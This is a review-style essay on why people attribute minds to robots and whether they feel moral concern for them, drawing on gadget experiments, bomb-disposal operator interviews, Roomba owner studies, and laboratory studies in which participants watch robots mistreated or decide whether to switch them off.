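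Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested whether the wish to predict and control things leads people to see minds in them. In one experiment, 32 people read short descriptions of 30 gadgets, including Clocky, a furry alarm clock that makes it hard to keep pressing snooze. Half the participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them. The other half read only that it would do one or the other. Everyone then rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, with instructions to take the words literally. The gadgets averaged 2.02 out of 7 when described as unpredictable and 1.69 when described as predictable. Each gadget was described both ways, so its appearance cannot explain the difference.

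In another of their experiments, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum typed ten yes-or-no questions into what they believed was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot, and got answers in random order. Those who received five yeses and five noes rated it 1.87 out of 5 on similar traits, compared with 1.57 for those who received eight yeses and 1.26 for those who received eight noes. Only the difference between the evenly split and mostly-no groups was statistically reliable on its own. Visitors did not find the erratic, evenly split version more likeable than the others.

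These scores are very low. Both scales start at 1, which means "not at all", and unpredictability moved people's answers only slightly further from it. Waytz and colleagues also scanned the brains of 23 volunteers and found that unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a region that people use when they think about other minds. They suggest that seeing a mind in a gadget may be more than a figure of speech. That is possible, but they acknowledge that the region is also involved in other things, such as processing rewards.

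People can see a mind in a machine without being kind to it. Waytz and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of people scolded their computers when something went wrong and 73% cursed them. Their ratings also combine intentions with emotions, and people don't pity a printer just because it seems to malfunction on purpose. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) write in *Social Cognition Unbound* that seeing something as humanlike affects whether it seems worthy of moral care. That is plausible, but studies of unpredictable gadgets cannot establish it.

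Designers can do quite a lot to reduce unpredictability, and they have other reasons to do so. For example, tightening the loose steering that Mark Del Giorno blamed for his Army robot's personality would make the robot easier to drive as well as less lifelike. Showing the operator what the robot is about to do might also help. But no one can make a robot fully predictable on rubble, and some cheap robots, such as early Roombas, move partly at random to cover the floor. The theory would be wrong about this factor if people who had learned to predict a machine perfectly still saw just as much mind in it.

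The same factor may explain why danger matters. People also anthropomorphised more when Waytz and colleagues gave them an incentive to predict what a thing would do, and in the last experiment anthropomorphising something made it seem easier to understand. Someone whose life depends on a robot has a very strong incentive to predict what it will do. The linguist Ingrid Piller gave Quartz a similar explanation, saying that sailors named their ships and knights their swords because they wanted to believe the thing had an interest in keeping them safe. No one in the gadget experiments was in danger, so applying the results to a bomb-disposal team is a guess.

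### Whether lonely people see more minds

The need for company has held up less well in later tests as an explanation for anthropomorphism. Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) reported in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* that chronically lonely people anthropomorphised more, as did people the researchers had made to feel lonely. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, a team led by Jennifer Bartz later found the link again in a larger sample, and also found that people anthropomorphised less after writing about someone close to them.

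But *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 885 Americans about the same kinds of gadgets and found weak or no support for the link with chronic loneliness. The editor's assessment, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Chambers, 2024), calls this broadly a non-replication. A reviewer, John Protzko, worried that the anthropomorphism scores were too low. Low scores can hide a real relationship, because if nearly everyone answers "not at all", lonely people can't score much differently from others. But low scores probably don't fully explain the result, since the same survey found that people anthropomorphised gadgets more when they thought them less controllable. Protzko also expected critics to complain that the gadgets were out of date, and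 pointed out that they would have complained about new gadgets as well.

An experiment by Jianning Dang and Li Liu produced nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes how they asked 299 Chinese adults, apart from a control group, to remember times when they had felt either connected to others or disconnected from them. Everyone then watched a short video of a man knocking over a robot and rated its ability to think, feel pain or have free will. The people who felt connected gave the robot higher ratings, while those who felt disconnected rated it much as the control group did. Dang and Liu think that people who feel accepted become more interested in meeting others, and that this interest extends to robots.

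This is hard to reconcile with Bartz's result, in which thinking about a close relationship made people anthropomorphise less. Perhaps people see a robot, unlike a household gadget, as someone new to meet, but nobody in Dang and Liu's studies met a real robot. If the need for company leads people to see minds in machines, lonelier people should do so more, and making people feel cut off should strengthen the tendency. Each prediction has now failed at least once, so the need for company is the weakest part of the theory. Lonely people might still become more attached to robots than other people do, even if they are no more likely to see minds in them.

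### What a designer can remove

van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, observe that robotics researchers mostly look for causes in design, such as a voice, legs instead of wheels, or two cameras instead of one, while psychologists look for them in human social cognition. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) proposes separate words for the two sides, with "anthropomimesis" for humanlike design and "anthropomorphism" for what people perceive. Designers directly control only anthropomimesis. The paper also cites a review of 57 studies that used seven definitions of anthropomorphism between them, which is a reason not to compare the size of effects across studies.

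Time spent together is the hardest cause to classify, because it probably has opposite effects on different responses. If Heyselaar is right, automatic politeness fades as a machine becomes familiar. But Chandler and Schwarz (2010) note that people can feel love and trust for objects with no humanlike cues, and that their connection to special objects can grow over time. An owner may therefore stop thanking her robot within a month but refuse to part with it five years later. Designers have little influence over how long people spend with a robot. An employer could rotate robots between teams, although this would somewhat reduce operators' skill with a particular machine.

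The table sorts the causes by who could address them. Several fall under more than one heading because the same feature can be decorative on one robot and essential to another.

| Cause | Expected effect | Where it comes from | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Brings knowledge about humans or animals to mind | Mostly the designer; sometimes the job, as when a robot needs legs for stairs | Leave off eyes, faces and fur |
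| Self-propelled motion | Makes the robot seem to start its own actions | The job, for any mobile robot | Avoid movements that look like chasing or flinching |
| Unpredictability | Leads people to explain the robot by a mind | Partly the designer, partly the terrain and the task | Fix mechanical quirks and show what the robot will do next |
| Speech | Sets off social habits, perhaps less as people get used to it | The designer, unless the job is to talk | Use lights, tones or plain text |
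| Shared danger | Gives people a strong reason to predict the robot and to want it on their side | The job | Almost nothing |
| Loneliness | May increase the wish for company, though the evidence is mixed | The user | Nothing directly |
| Time spent together | Weakens the effect of novelty but can strengthen attachment | The user and the setting | Very little; an employer can rotate robots |

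## Field studies of robots built only as tools

Shared danger and time spent together, both common in bomb-disposal teams, are among the causes a designer can do least about. Robot vacuum cleaners should be an easier case for robot asceticism because nobody's life depends on one. People have bought millions of them, and researchers have followed some owners for months. If owners treat even these machines as persons or animals, and go to trouble for the machines' sake, it would be hard to say what else a designer could leave out.

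### Bomb-disposal teams

All 23 people Carpenter interviewed defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system. Rashad, an Army staff sergeant, said teams use robots "because they're expendable".

Many of them complained that the robots were unreliable. Aaron, also in the Army, said that if his team felt anything towards a robot, it was usually anger and frustration. The robot kept losing its radio link, and sometimes it spun in circles for no reason he could find. Mino, an Air Force sergeant, had little confidence in a robot that swerved out of control and knocked things over. Aaron and Mino mostly wanted a robot that worked, though the erratic behaviour may also have made the robots seem somewhat alive, as one would expect from Waytz and colleagues' gadget experiments.

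Several interviewees dismissed the idea of attachment. Others told stories that sounded a lot like it. Carpenter sorts these stories by whether the operator spoke of the robot as an extension of himself, a mascot or animal, or something like a person.

David, a 22-year-old sergeant, called the robot "an extension of my hands". Simon, a Marine who had served much longer, said half-jokingly that you could tell an operator's attitude from how the robot worked. Carpenter cites research by Groom and others suggesting that people more readily see a robot as an extension of themselves when it looks less human. If so, plain design may change the kind of bond people form as well as its strength. Bryson should welcome this, since she suggested that owners think of a robot as an extension of their own mind, which leaves no separate being for them to owe anything to.

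Wade, a National Guard sergeant, named his robot Fido because it was like a dog. He kept it clean and charged, stowed it safely, and said he looked after it as well as he did his team members. But he also said he took this care for his team's safety, because one of them would have to walk up to the bomb if something happened to the robot.

Connor's team named every robot it had. Towards the end of their tour, three men were sleeping in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the aisle, and the youngest called it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle at night. After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team voted on a name for the new robot, choosing from the names of film stars and musicians. The soldier whose robot was called Scooby Doo refused a replacement, but Connor's team seems to have taken to theirs quite cheerfully.

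Brady, an Army sergeant, called his robot Elly and coaxed her with "C'mon honey" while she pulled explosives apart. When Carpenter asked whether danger to the robot had ever affected his decisions, he said "yes and no". He would much sooner lose a robot than a person, and he didn't think he would miss a particular one, because the team had spares. However, each robot had its own quirks, and after four months with one he did not want to learn another. This gave him a reason to protect Elly as a familiar tool. Bryson's rule about spare bodies seems to have worked on Brady, although the spares were not exact replacements.

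Jed, a senior Navy bomb technician, is harder to classify. When he lost a robot, he was angry, partly because he was now a step closer to having to leave the truck himself, and a little melancholy, because the robot had "given its life to save you". Then he remembered that it was a machine and was glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not his team. He finished with "Poor little fella." This is about as close as the interviews get to moral concern, but given that he was glad, he can hardly have thought that someone should have spared the robot.

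Much of this was humour. Ben, of the Air Force, described a friend whose robot blew up during an operation. The next day a sign appeared outside with the friend's name and, under it, the robot's supposed last words, asking why he had killed it. Ben felt some loss when a robot was destroyed, but he said it came nowhere near seeing a friend wounded. Soldiers also joke about things that upset them badly, so the sign does not prove that nobody minded. Carpenter also noticed that, of all their everyday tools, her interviewees used human language only for robots. Jed thought this was because the robot moved around "on its own or seemingly on its own" and did work that could have killed him. He knew that somebody was driving it, so knowing where the movements come from evidently does not entirely remove the impression that the robot moves on its own.

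Carpenter's interviews contain plenty of social reactions to robots, a fair amount of attachment and a trace of moral concern, but no sign that the operators believed robots were moral patients. The operators said clearly that robots did not merit humanlike treatment, and none described a team putting a person at greater risk to save a robot.

Carpenter acknowledges, though, that she learned less about whether their feelings influenced decisions, and warns that so small a sample may not represent bomb-disposal personnel in general. She went further in PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013), saying that if you feel emotionally attached to something, "it will affect your decision-making". She was talking about future robots with more lifelike bodies, and she may turn out to be right about them. But her own interviewees, including those who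 named their robots and talked to them, reported that their feelings did not affect their decisions.

### Funerals and a colonel's objection

The stories that reached the press are more dramatic than most of the interviews. Carpenter told the University of Washington that some personnel said they had held a funeral for a robot. PBS NewsHour reported a Reddit user's story about a robot that received a 21-gun salute.

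The only evidence for the salute is one pseudonymous post. The funerals probably happened, since Carpenter heard about them herself, but it is hard to know how seriously anyone took them. People who put up a sign written as if by a destroyed robot might well bury the robot as a joke. A team that has just survived an explosion also has its own reasons to hold a ceremony. A funeral takes little besides time and comes too late to help the robot, so it is better evidence of attachment than of moral concern.

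The story of the colonel who stopped a test as "inhumane" is different, because he acted while the robot could still be spared further damage. Hills repeats the story, which comes from a 2007 newspaper article by Joel Garreau, and Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* quotes the main passage. The robot, which Garreau described as modelled on a stick insect, found mines and blew them up, losing a limb each time, then got up and carried on with its remaining legs. When it was pulling itself forward with only one leg left, an engineer named Tilden was ecstatic at how well it was working. The colonel in command could not stand to watch and ordered the test stopped.

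If the story is accurate, it is the clearest case of moral concern for a working robot in any of these accounts. The colonel applied to a machine a standard that people normally keep for humans and animals, and he stopped a successful test early because of it. He gave up little by doing so, since nobody was waiting to cross the minefield. We cannot tell from the story what he would have done if sparing the robot had meant sending in a soldier.

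The story also calls for caution because the colonel is unnamed, and Tilden, the person best placed to tell it, could report what the colonel said but had to guess what he felt. An officer might call a test inhumane as a grim joke, or because he found it unpleasant and wanted it to end.

More importantly, the robot had legs. They were there for the job, but they made it look like an injured animal dragging itself along the ground, which a damaged PackBot on treads would not. The colonel was also watching the robot, not steering it. So the anecdote is weak evidence for Gunkel's claim that people respond this way even to machines without lifelike features. If anything, it suggests that a robot's body affects how people respond to it, and that a designer who can clear mines with wheels or treads should do so.

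### Roomba enthusiasts

The Roomba is a low disc that moves around the floor and beeps. In *My Roomba Is Rambo*, Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) looked for people who loved theirs. They collected 760 messages from an online Roomba forum and found some expression of intimacy in 188 of them, using a broad definition that included warmth, closeness and changes in how people behaved around the machine.

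The researchers then interviewed 30 of the forum's users in four countries, 18 by telephone and 12 by email. They chose people whose messages had already expressed strong ties to their Roomba without prompting. One interviewee owned nine Roombas and was expecting two more. This sample can show how strong attachment to a plain robot gets in people who are prone to it, but it provides almost no evidence of how common such people are.

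Of the 30 interviewees, 21 had named their Roomba and 18 felt that it had intentions, feelings or unique characteristics. When the researchers asked for details of everyone in the household, three people listed the Roomba, with its name and age. One woman said "He's my BABY!!" Another household had to exchange a faulty Roomba called Spot, and did so despite real reservations about the company sending back a different one.

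It is doubtful that any of these people believed the Roomba was a moral patient. The figure of 18 counts owners who attributed feelings, intentions or mere quirks to their robot, so it may include many who thought only that it was stubborn. One man with two Roombas and a mopping robot described one Roomba as crazy and the other as refined, although he knew that they ran much the same software. Another scolded two of his robots when they nearly collided in the kitchen, and was surprised at himself. Both men treated the robots as characters while knowing what they were, which is close to what Bryson is prepared to allow.

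Twenty-seven of the 30 enthusiast households had also altered their homes to suit the robot. One owner threw away a shaggy living-room rug because the Roomba kept "getting frustrated" with it, one taped down the tassels on a carpet before every run, and one bought a new refrigerator with enough room underneath for the robot. The owners got cleaner floors in return, so these changes don't show that they thought the robot deserved them, just as people may widen a gate for a car without thinking that the car deserves it.

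Some owners' remarks about tidying up are a better sign of moral concern. When Sung and colleagues asked whether it was a burden to pick things up off the floor before the Roomba ran, people answered that it was a token of appreciation for the robot's hard work, and some said it was the least they could do. Others felt sorry for the Roomba when it got stuck and went to rescue it. If they meant this, they were doing something for the robot's sake, though it took only a few minutes of housework that also helped the robot clean.

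Sung and colleagues thought these answers showed something close to guilt, and wondered whether the relationship resembled that of a master and a servant. This is awkward for both sides of the argument. Bryson wanted robots to be servants so that their owners would have no obligations to them, but these owners felt slightly obliged to a vacuum cleaner. Gunkel worries that commanding robots could corrupt people, but the owners seem, if anything, to have become more considerate.

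### Reading character into a random path

Most of the interviewees saw personality in the way the Roomba moved. An owner could see that the machine was doing a job, but she could not predict where it would turn next because its path was partly random. When it hit the same wall several times or kept missing one spot, she could easily attribute this to her Roomba's personality. Two identical machines in different rooms would get stuck on different furniture and so appear to have different characters. Dust in the sensors could make a Roomba circle in one place, which owners called the "Circle Dance".

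The random path was an engineering choice, and a designer who wanted people to see less character in the robot could choose something else. Many newer robot vacuums map the house and clean it in rows. If randomness explains most of the effect, their owners should be less inclined to talk about personality. But they may not be, because a robot that follows a plan may look cleverer and can still get stuck under a chair. To test this fairly, researchers would put both kinds of software into the same model of robot and visit the owners after a few months. They would need many homes, because families adapt to robot vacuums in very different ways. In *Adaptation Profiles in First-Time Robot Users*, Montalván, Shin and colleagues (2017) followed only eight families in Peru and South Korea with a newer Samsung robot vacuum, and described five separate profiles.

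Some designers will want to keep a robot's personality. Based on their interviews, Sung and colleagues suggested that features owners find hard to understand could make household appliances more engaging. They also noticed that people who loved their Roombas forgave breakdowns, and one woman kept buying replacements although the early models did not last. A manufacturer that followed Bryson would have to give up some of that loyalty.

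Some evidence suggests that an ordinary vacuum cleaner does not have the same effect. NSF's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life* describes a study in which Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University gave six families either a Roomba or a stick vacuum with similar cleaning power, and kept in touch with them for a year. The stick vacuum changed nobody's routine. With the Roomba, more men and children joined in the cleaning, and a 13-year-old girl gradually took the robot over and moved it into her bedroom. Some people talked to it as it worked, and one woman said "Excuse me" when she bumped into it.

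Forlizzi attributes the difference to the Roomba's autonomous and partly intelligent behaviour. With six families, it could also be due to chance, or to a robot being more of a novelty than a stick vacuum. One woman said she called her Roomba Manuel because it seemed to have a little intelligence and was "doing the work of a person". A designer could perhaps make a robot vacuum seem less intelligent, but it would still have to do a person's work to be useful. Of the four responses, the study shows social reactions and, in the girl's case, probably attachment. Nobody in it seems to have thought that the Roomba could be wronged, or to have given anything up for its sake.

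### How many owners do this

Estimates of how many people name a Roomba vary enormously, and much of the variation probably comes from how the researchers found them.

| Owners | How they came to take part | Named the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 30 enthusiasts in four countries | Researchers picked them from a Roomba forum | 21 (70%) |
| 30 households in the Atlanta area | Researchers gave them a Roomba | 13 (43%) in the first two weeks |
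| 379 owners, nearly all in the United States | Most answered a notice on the classified-advertising site Craigslist | 87 (23%) |
| 9 households in Switzerland | Researchers gave them a Roomba | 1 (11%) |

*Housewives or Technophiles?*, a survey of 379 Roomba owners by Sung, Grinter and colleagues, is the best guide to ordinary behaviour. Its sample is still biased, since the respondents were mostly young and well educated, and people who had given up on their Roomba were missing. But the researchers offered a five-dollar gift card and got over 400 answers in less than seven hours, so at least some respondents presumably took part for the gift card and not out of devotion to the robot.

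Most respondents, 276 people, had watched their Roomba for fun, and 141 had played or experimented with it, sometimes by kicking it. Only 44 had given it a personality and 42 had talked to it. Sung and colleagues, who had previously studied Roomba enthusiasts, called these rates relatively low. About half of the respondents had modified their homes, compared with nine in ten of the enthusiasts.

Sung and colleagues also report that they found no statistical relationship in the survey between talking to a Roomba and giving it a personality, but their own figures suggest a strong one. Of the 42 people who talked to their robot, 18 also gave it a personality, compared with 26 of the other 337. Still, more than half of those who talked to their robot did not give it a personality, which is a reason not to treat talking to a machine as a sign of anything deeper.

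Pet owners were about three times as likely as others to see a personality in their Roomba (33 of 188 did, compared with 11 of 185). Epley and colleagues would probably say that pet owners think of animals readily, so they apply ideas about animals to other things that move around the floor. That would be another cause that designers can't control.

People who had named their Roomba were also a little more satisfied with it, rating it 4.99 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.57 among those who had not. Sung and colleagues could not tell whether naming a robot makes people like it or people name the robots they already like. A company might encourage naming anyway, in case it raises satisfaction.

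These are mostly social reactions, with some attachment among the people who bought a second Roomba because they loved the first. The survey had no question about whether damaging a Roomba would be wrong, so it cannot measure moral concern or belief. The modest standard of success requires only fewer or weaker responses. By that standard the results are fairly encouraging, because roughly three-quarters of ordinary owners had not named their Roomba.

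### After the novelty

People who name their Roomba do so early and tend to keep using the name without thinking about it, so the number of named Roombas is a poor measure of how people feel about them later. Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) took a better approach in *Robots in the Wild*. They gave Roombas to 30 households that had never owned a robotic appliance, visited them over six months, and asked at each visit what the household had done with the robot.

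Most households said at two weeks that they watched the Roomba for fun, but hardly any said so at six months. The number that talked to it fell less steeply, from 19 households early on to 12 at the end. One household had tried 10 of the 11 activities on the researchers' list by the second week and reported none of them at the final visit, not even cleaning. These declines fit Heyselaar's novelty explanation. One woman said she no longer kept track of how she used the Roomba, just as she did not think about how she used her refrigerator.

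Some people may still have felt something for their Roomba after the novelty wore off. Sung and colleagues noticed that participants began to speak of the robot as part of the family after about two months. This is not strong evidence of growing attachment, since people say the same about old cars.

Another participant shows that people can name a robot without being much attached to it. The day after she got her Roomba, she emailed the researchers that she had renamed it from Andreas to Ricky, because he seemed more like a Ricky. When Ricky later broke down and the researchers asked her to try to solve the problem herself, she suspected them of having programmed it to fail. She wrote that this was cruel, meaning cruel to her rather than to the robot, and told them to "just fix this machine".

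The Swiss households showed even less attachment to the robot. Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, also gave out Roombas and followed nine households for six months. Children gave toys rides on the robot or pretended it was a shark, but much of this play soon stopped. The one person who named her Roomba called it Elvis, apparently for fun. Several people did not want it in sight in the living room, and a woman who painted at home felt it disturbed the mood of her workroom. Fink and colleagues concluded that social behaviour towards the robot was rare and did not last, and that probably nobody saw it as a social agent.

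Culture may explain part of the difference from Atlanta, but nine households are too few to say. Fink and colleagues also asked people to rate their attachment at each visit, but had to discard the ratings because the two interviewers had explained "attachment" differently.

One participant, a 71-year-old woman who lived with a dog and two tortoises, told the researchers after some hesitation that she felt emotionally attached to the Roomba. She confirmed several times that it was a companion to her. At first she collected dust by hand while it worked, because she would have felt bad not helping it a little. Before going on holiday, she phoned the researchers to ask whether she should lend the robot to a neighbour, because she worried that it might lack attention while she was away.

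This is the closest any of the Roomba studies comes to showing moral concern for the robot, and perhaps even a belief that it could be wronged. She did not name it, which is another reason not to rely on counting names. She also went to some trouble for it, though only a telephone call and a little dusting. But she let it clean only the kitchen, because it might have marked her Persian carpets elsewhere, and she stopped using it after about three months.

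## Experiments on empathy for robots known to be machines

The woman who worried that her Roomba would lack attention may have half believed that it could. Field researchers can seldom determine whether an owner believes such a thing, because they have to wait for something to happen to the robot and then rely on the owner's account. Laboratory researchers can mistreat a robot on purpose and watch how people react. Gunkel cites two such experiments as evidence that people feel for robots even when they know the robots are machines.

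Nobody in these experiments mistook a robot for a person or an animal, but someone can know that a robot is a machine and still wonder whether it feels anything. The researchers rarely checked whether participants had such doubts. If someone pities a robot that she is sure feels nothing, she can't help her reaction, and explaining how the robot works probably won't remove it. Someone who is unsure may just be careful, and better information could change her mind.

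### A toy dinosaur in distress

Pleo is a small robot dinosaur that the company Ugobe sold as a toy. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013) showed people one video of someone treating Pleo kindly and another of someone torturing it. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the study had 40 volunteers, and Pleo purred and babbled in the friendly video but cried and choked in the torture video. The torture video raised people's physiological arousal. They also reported feeling worse after it than after the friendly video, and they expressed concern for the robot.

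Bodily measures such as skin response show that a person is aroused, but not what caused the arousal. Choking noises are unpleasant to hear, and a recording of them might have made people sweat even without a robot. The questionnaires are more informative, because people said they were concerned for the robot itself. However, people who have just watched a torture video can guess that a decent person would express concern, so their answers may not reflect what they felt.

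Other researchers later showed Pleo videos to 62 people and analysed their facial expressions, which are harder to fake than questionnaire answers. People who saw the torture video showed expressions associated with displeasure more often, and they again reported worse feelings. So the basic result seems to hold, although people can find a video unpleasant without pitying the robot.

Some of the original volunteers had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, but they reacted no differently from the others. So what the volunteers felt was probably not attachment, which takes longer to form.

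Pleo is also very different from a tool robot. Its designers shaped it like a baby animal and gave it a voice for complaining, and unlike a PackBot, it chokes when someone handles it roughly. The videos are good evidence that people react to a robot whose designers wanted them to, but Bryson never denied that they would.

### Knives, needles and brain signals

Gunkel's other example is a study from Japan. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 students while they looked at photographs of hands. Some pictures showed an everyday accident, such as a knife cutting a finger, and matching pictures showed the knife a short distance away. Half of the hands were human and half robotic.

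Between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the students' brains responded more strongly to the painful pictures than to the harmless ones, whether the hand was human or robotic. Earlier, between 350 and 500 milliseconds, responses to painful and harmless pictures differed reliably only for human hands. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to take a robot's perspective. But a direct comparison of the two kinds of hand fell just short of statistical significance, and they advise caution about this part of the result.

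The later response may not be empathy. The students occasionally had to say whether the picture they had just seen was painful, so they had a reason to look for pain throughout. Suzuki and colleagues mention earlier research in which this response shrank when people were not paying attention to the pain. A student could therefore have produced it just by classifying a picture as painful, without feeling sympathy for the hand. The strength of the brain responses also did not correlate with the students' scores on two empathy questionnaires, though 15 people are too few to rule out a connection.

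When the researchers asked the students directly how much pain each hand was in, the students' ratings differed more between painful and harmless pictures for human hands than for robot hands. This suggests that people did not treat the two as equivalent, even though the robot hand had the same basic shape as a human one. Suzuki and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with a robot hand that looks very different, for example one without fingers, and the claw of a PackBot would be suitable.

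*Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* (Chin, Haring and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of pictures. The researchers showed 39 students at the University of Denver ten human faces and ten robot faces, with and without a needle piercing the skin or casing, and used near-infrared light to measure blood flow at the front of the brain. They found no difference between the responses to human pain and robot pain, but the measurements also did not differ between pictures with a needle and pictures without one. Because the method did not detect a response to the needle even in human faces, the result doesn't show that people feel the same for both, and it is weak evidence about how they respond to robot pain.

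The students rated faces with needles as being in more pain. The needle raised their ratings by almost the same amount for robots and humans, though they rated human faces higher overall. Before the main experiment, Chin and colleagues had asked 63 people online to describe in single words what each face was feeling. "Pain" was the most common word for faces with needles, and people used it 179 times for robots and 167 times for humans. But asking what a robot is feeling implies that it feels something, and most people who answer surveys accept a question's premise. Some people seem to have resisted it, since "broken" was among the ten most common words for robots but not for humans.

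Chin and colleagues also found that in students who said they were easily upset by other people's distress, one brain region responded more strongly to the needles, for robots as well as humans. If that holds up, part of the reaction depends on a trait that robot designers can't change.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and some of her colleagues had earlier scanned the brains of 14 people while showing them a human, a Pleo or a green box being treated well or badly. Later researchers disagree about what the study found. Suzuki and colleagues describe a stronger response to violence against humans in part of the brain's emotional circuitry. Chin and colleagues mention differences between humans and robots in their introduction, but in their discussion they cite the same study as finding none. People's brains may respond to both in a similar pattern but more strongly to humans, which would explain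 the conflicting descriptions. In any case, the sample is too small to support firm conclusions.

### Telling people to harm a robot

People have nothing to decide when they only look at pictures. Several researchers have gone further and asked people to switch off, shock or smash a robot in front of them.

| Robot | What the researchers asked for | How many people did it |
|---|---|---|
| iCat, with a cat's face, begging to stay on | Switch it off for good | 38 of 38 |
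| A robot with a face and arms, complaining of pain | Give it shocks of up to 450 volts | 20 of 20 |
| Microbug, a small crawling robot that cannot speak | Smash it with a hammer | 25 of 25 |
| Nao, a small humanoid, saying nothing | Switch it off if they liked | 41 of 42 |
| Nao, pleading to stay on | Switch it off if they liked | 30 of 43 |

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played Mastermind, a game of guessing hidden colours, for eight minutes with help from the iCat robot. The written instructions warned them that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. An experimenter then told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, and the iCat started begging. They had to turn a dial to switch it off, and the robot's speech slowed as they turned it.

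People took 34.5 seconds on average to switch off an iCat robot that had been clever and agreeable, compared with 11.8 seconds for one that had been stupid and disagreeable. Bartneck and colleagues think people hesitated because the robot seemed more alive to them. People might also have waited because they were curious about what a clever robot would say next, or because they weren't sure the experimenter really wanted them to switch it off. The group that took longest had only eight people, and their times varied a great deal, so one or two slow participants could have made much of the difference. The researchers say to treat the results with great care.

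In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) copied one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person increasingly severe electric shocks for making mistakes. In Milgram's experiment, 40% of the volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. When Bartneck and Hu replaced the person with a robot that shook its arms and said the shocks were hurting it, every participant did. They seemed to feel for the robot, but they continued when the experimenter pressed them to. Bartneck and Hu also mention an experiment in which 17 of 20 people gave the maximum shock to a virtual human.

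Comparing Dutch students and university staff with Americans from decades earlier is rough, but the difference is large, and people evidently had fewer qualms about a robot than about a human. They may still have had some, since many of Milgram's volunteers obeyed while visibly distressed by what they were doing to a human. Obedience shows only that concern for the victim was too weak to overcome the experimenter's authority, not that it was absent. The robot version is therefore hard for either side to interpret, because Bryson can say that feelings did not stop people from following instructions, while Gunkel can say that people had those feelings.

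Bartneck and Hu also told 25 design students to kill a Microbug, a robot that crawls towards light. A computer had supposedly found that the robot was not intelligent enough, and the students had to destroy it so that it would not pass on its "genes". Most giggled or laughed while hitting it, according to a later review. The laughter might have released tension, as it did for some of Milgram's volunteers, or the students may just have enjoyed smashing something. None of the students reported serious concerns afterwards.

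The Microbug is the closest to a tool robot in these experiments, because it has no voice and does nothing to ask for mercy. It would be useful to know whether people hesitated less with it than with the iCat, but the researchers could not measure hesitation because a faulty camera recorded no sound for two-thirds of the students.

### When a robot objects and people have a choice

When people are ordered to do something, it is hard to find out what they would do by choice. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), participants could choose whether to switch off the robot Nao. The 85 participants, nearly all students, planned a week of activities with Nao and then answered its questions about things like pizza and pasta. After about ten minutes, a voice from a loudspeaker told them that they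 could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao then begged half of them not to, saying it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

When the humanoid robot Nao pleaded, 30% of the participants left it on, compared with 2% when it said nothing. The other 70% of those who heard the plea tried to switch it off, although it had just said it was frightened and nobody had ordered them to.

Nao had been friendly with some participants, telling them jokes and saying it looked forward to its birthday, while with others it had kept to the task. The friendliness did not reliably affect whether they switched it off, but it did affect how much they liked the robot, and those who liked it more felt more stress after the decision. The plea, by contrast, appears to have changed what some participants did. If this holds generally, a designer who follows Bryson should worry more about a robot that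 begs than about one that tells jokes, though one experiment with students is hardly enough to settle it.

The hesitation times were also not what the researchers expected. When Nao pleaded, people who switched it off waited an average of 14.4 seconds after a businesslike conversation and 6.2 seconds after a friendly one. When it did not plead, they waited 4 or 5 seconds. If hesitation measured sympathy, people should have waited longest for the friendly robot. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea surprised people more when it came from a robot that had never mentioned a feeling before. This gives reason to doubt that people who hesitated over the iCat did so out of sympathy.

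Of the 14 people who left Nao on, eight said they felt sorry for it because of its fear, and six said they did not want to act against its will. People also said they had simply been given a choice, wanted to see what the robot would do next, or were afraid of doing something wrong, and some gave more than one reason. Feeling sorry for Nao comes close to the moral concern at issue in this dispute, and the eight people who reported it were roughly a fifth of those who heard the plea.

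It is less certain that these eight felt sorry for something they knew could not be afraid. One student wrote that a good human does not want to put "anything or anyone" in a position to experience fear. This student seems to have thought the robot might really be frightened, or at least not to have considered whether it could be. Leaving the robot on also required no sacrifice, since nobody needed it switched off. Bryson would probably not mind an owner leaving a robot on overnight out of pity if it used little electricity.

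### Judging that someone has wronged a robot

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people 16 video clips in which either a human or a robot was abused, and asked how morally acceptable the behaviour was. They found no significant difference between the ratings for human and robot victims.

Viewers' judgment of the attacker explains this result better than a belief that beating a robot is as bad as beating a human. Such a belief would be hard to reconcile with 20 out of 20 people giving a robot the maximum shock. A man who beats a robot seems violent and may be destroying someone else's property, and people can condemn him for that without thinking he has wronged the robot. To measure moral concern, researchers would have to ask whether the robot itself deserved better, and check that the answer did not depend on what the viewer thought of the man.

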